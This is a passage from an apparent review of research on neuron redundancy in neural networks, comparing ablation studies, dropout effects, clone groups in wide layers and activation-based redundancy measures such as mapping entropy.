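Gutknecht and colleagues tested more directly whether a network can safely lose information that other neurons also carry. They trained ten small fully connected networks on MNIST, each with five hidden layers, three of which had five neurons each. They restricted activations to eight levels so that they could calculate information exactly. Then they set each of the 150 neurons in the five-neuron layers to zero, one at a time, and measured the drop in accuracy.

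A neuron's contribution to $\bar v$, the share of the layer's information that only that neuron provides, predicted the damage fairly well. The Spearman correlation was 0.47 in the first of the three layers, 0.61 in the second, 0.83 in the third and 0.72 for all neurons together. Weight norms, activation statistics and a gradient-based estimate mostly did not predict the damage consistently.

This supports the idea that networks can tolerate losing information that is available elsewhere in the layer. Gutknecht and colleagues explain that the prediction is imperfect because a neuron's unique information gives only a lower limit on the damage from removing the neuron. If other neurons carry all the same information, ideal later layers would lose nothing, but the actual later layers have fixed weights and may not use those neurons in the right way.

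They also trained networks with a mild form of dropout that silenced one random neuron in a chosen layer on every pass. This reduced that layer's vulnerability by a factor of about 100. Removing a neuron reduced accuracy by less than 0.3 percent on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 percent in the ordinary networks. Redundancy rose only moderately, and only in the first of the three layers. The networks became less dependent on individual neurons, even though each neuron by itself did not provide much more information about the digit.

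Dropout also trains the later layers to work when a neuron is missing, which may have helped. The experiment can't separate this effect from the change in how the layer stores information.

It is also unclear how well the measure would work for the much wider layers of an ordinary image classifier, because it can't predict which units matter if they all score zero. In a convolutional autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, Gutknecht and colleagues found a vulnerability of approximately zero in every convolutional layer. This is not surprising, because about 17 bits are enough to tell the network's 100,000 training images apart, and a layer with up to 2,048 activations can probably do this without any particular one.

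### Deep layers

If units with low RS are hard to replace, removing them should do a lot of damage. In the VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, RS was small for all units in deep layers, so each of them should matter a lot. But in all three networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, removing units from later layers did less damage than removing units from early layers.

They used different networks from Chen and colleagues, but both studies included a fully connected network with the same layer sizes, from 128 to 2,048 neurons. One was trained on MNIST and the other on CIFAR-10. RS was nearly the same in every layer, whereas ablation did more damage in the early layers.

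Layer width explains part of this mismatch. Removing one neuron from a layer of 2,048 should usually do less damage than removing one from a layer of 128, because it is a much smaller part of the layer. RS is also the share of a layer's units that respond more strongly than the target, so a lower RS in a wider layer can mean more such units. An RS of 0.02 is about ten units in a layer of 512, while an RS of 0.1 is only about six in a layer of 64. If a few good substitutes are enough, a deep unit with a lower RS might be easier to replace than an early one.

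Gutknecht and colleagues avoided the problem of width in their MNIST networks by comparing three layers of the same size. In every run, the first of these layers had lower redundancy at the end of training than the two deeper ones, and it was also more vulnerable. This fits the ablation results and contradicts the idea that deep units are hard to replace, though the evidence comes only from very small networks.

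In ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, Casper and colleagues found no consistent relation between a layer's depth and how many prunable or redundant units it had. How easily a network can lose a unit probably depends on the architecture, the dataset and the layer's width as well as its depth.

### Wide final layers

The clearest case of replaceable units that are also individually unimportant is in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), a doctoral thesis written in 2022. Doimo took networks with a very wide last hidden layer and set all but a random group of that layer's neurons to zero, without retraining.

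On a variant of MNIST, about 50 of the layer's 512 neurons were enough to classify almost all the training images correctly. About 100 of 512 were enough on CIFAR-10, and about 200 of 1,024 on CIFAR-100. A linear function of any such group could also reconstruct the whole layer's activations almost perfectly. Doimo calls these groups clones because each contains nearly the same information as the full layer, apart from some random noise.

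The existing output weights probably still work so well because each class score is a sum of many similar contributions. Removing a random four fifths of these contributions shrinks all the scores by roughly the same factor, so the highest score usually stays the highest.

Although each of the extra neurons is easy to replace, together they average out noise, which reduces error on new images. A group of neurons large enough to be a clone has a higher test error than an ensemble of the widest networks, and this gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size. Cutting the group to a quarter of its size therefore roughly doubles the gap, as long as the remaining neurons still form a clone.

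Clones appeared only in networks that used weight decay and continued training until they made almost no errors on the training images. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network was not enough to produce clones.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had no clones, even with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer, and half of those neurons could not reconstruct the rest. The network still misclassified about 8 percent of its training images. Replaceability may therefore be much more common in networks trained on small datasets, which would be another reason not to apply Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results to larger ones. But the experiment removed neurons at random, so it doesn't show whether selective neurons are especially replaceable.

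### Finding redundant units without labels

Two studies from 2026 use only activations to choose which units to remove. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (Wang, 2026) scores a unit by how its relationships with its neighbours in the same layer change when the activation function is applied. The method builds two graphs that link units with similar responses, one from their values before the activation function and one from their values after it. A unit gets a low score if its links contribute little to the main differences between the graphs, and Wang considers such a unit redundant. The method standardizes each unit's values first, so it avoids RS's dependence on scale.

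Wang tested the score by removing small groups of units from LeNet-5 on MNIST without retraining. Removing high-scoring groups lowered accuracy by 0.72 percentage points more than removing low-scoring groups. The score therefore has some connection to importance, but the result doesn't show that low-scoring units are replaceable. The network might hardly use them, in which case Casper and colleagues would call them prunable but not necessarily redundant.

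In a separate experiment, Wang removed about half of the parameters from several small networks and then retrained them. Accuracy was as good as before or slightly better. On CIFAR-10, for example, an AlexNet went from 68.6 to 71.7 percent. But this network was trained for only five epochs before the removal and another five afterwards, so the gain may simply come from the extra training. Retraining also lets the remaining units take on new functions, so good accuracy afterwards doesn't show that the original network could do without the removed units.

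Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, choose which neurons to keep by minimizing a quantity called mapping entropy:

$$S_{map} = \sum_{\phi} p(\phi) \log \frac{p(\phi)}{\bar p(\phi)}$$

Here $\phi$ is a pattern of positive and negative activations across the whole layer, and $p(\phi)$ is how often it occurs. $\bar p(\phi)$ is computed from the selected neurons alone, by dividing the probability of each of their patterns equally among the full-layer patterns that match it. A low value means the selected neurons preserve most of the layer's statistical structure.

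The tests used networks with a single hidden layer of 30 neurons. The selected groups usually did better than random groups of the same size, both on a synthetic classification task and on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart. The advantage was greatest for small groups. On the synthetic task, it was clear with 8 or 12 neurons but had nearly disappeared with 22.

The synthetic task also shows that information can survive a removal without the network being able to use it. Half of the hidden neurons had weights concentrated on a few inputs, and the other half had weights that alternated between positive and negative across the input. Either half alone could separate the two classes, but with the original decision threshold, accuracy fell to chance, about 50 percent, because almost every image from one class ended up on the wrong side.

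After re-fitting a single number, the output bias, either half could replace the other. An ordinary ablation, without this adjustment, would have suggested that both halves were essential.

Mapping entropy also ignores outgoing weights, so it would treat copies with weights of 5 and −4 as interchangeable. And it can treat near-copies as different even when they have almost the same function. Mele and colleagues trained a network of 10 neurons to reproduce the output of one with two, and its neurons formed groups of near-copies. With exact copies, the method picked one neuron from each group, but in the trained network it did not represent both groups equally until it kept four neurons.

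### Removing a unit together with its substitutes

A unit can be unimportant because the network hardly uses it or because other units can take its place. Researchers can distinguish these cases by removing several units together, but not by removing them one at a time. Suppose that removing either unit A or unit B alone lowers accuracy by one point. If the network hardly uses either, removing both should lower accuracy by about two points. If they can replace each other, removing both could lower it by 20.

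Morcos and colleagues reasoned that training with dropout could lead a network with enough capacity to copy information to several units, but to make only as many copies as it needed to withstand the dropout. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST with dropout probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The networks lost little training accuracy until the fraction of units removed after training reached the dropout probability. Beyond this point, networks that had memorized random labels got worse much faster than networks trained on true labels. This fits the idea that a network can lose any one of a group of units but still need the group, although the experiment didn't identify the copies.

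In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six partly substitutable neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of these neurons barely changed the model's predictions, but removing several could disrupt them.

Chen and colleagues' explanation could be tested in the same way. If selective early units matter little because others replace them, removing a selective unit along with the units that respond more strongly to its preferred image should do much more damage than we would expect from removing each unit separately. Removing the selective unit along with random units of similar importance would provide a baseline.

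Ranadive and colleagues' group ablations come close to this test. If the selective channels in the early and middle modules mainly replaced each other, removing them together should have been especially harmful, but it did less damage than removing random channels. The remaining unselective channels could have replaced them, though, so the result doesn't rule out replacement.

A simple correlation between RS and importance would be harder to interpret, because units with small activations tend to have high RS and removing them usually changes little. High RS could therefore correlate with low importance even if no unit in the layer can replace another.
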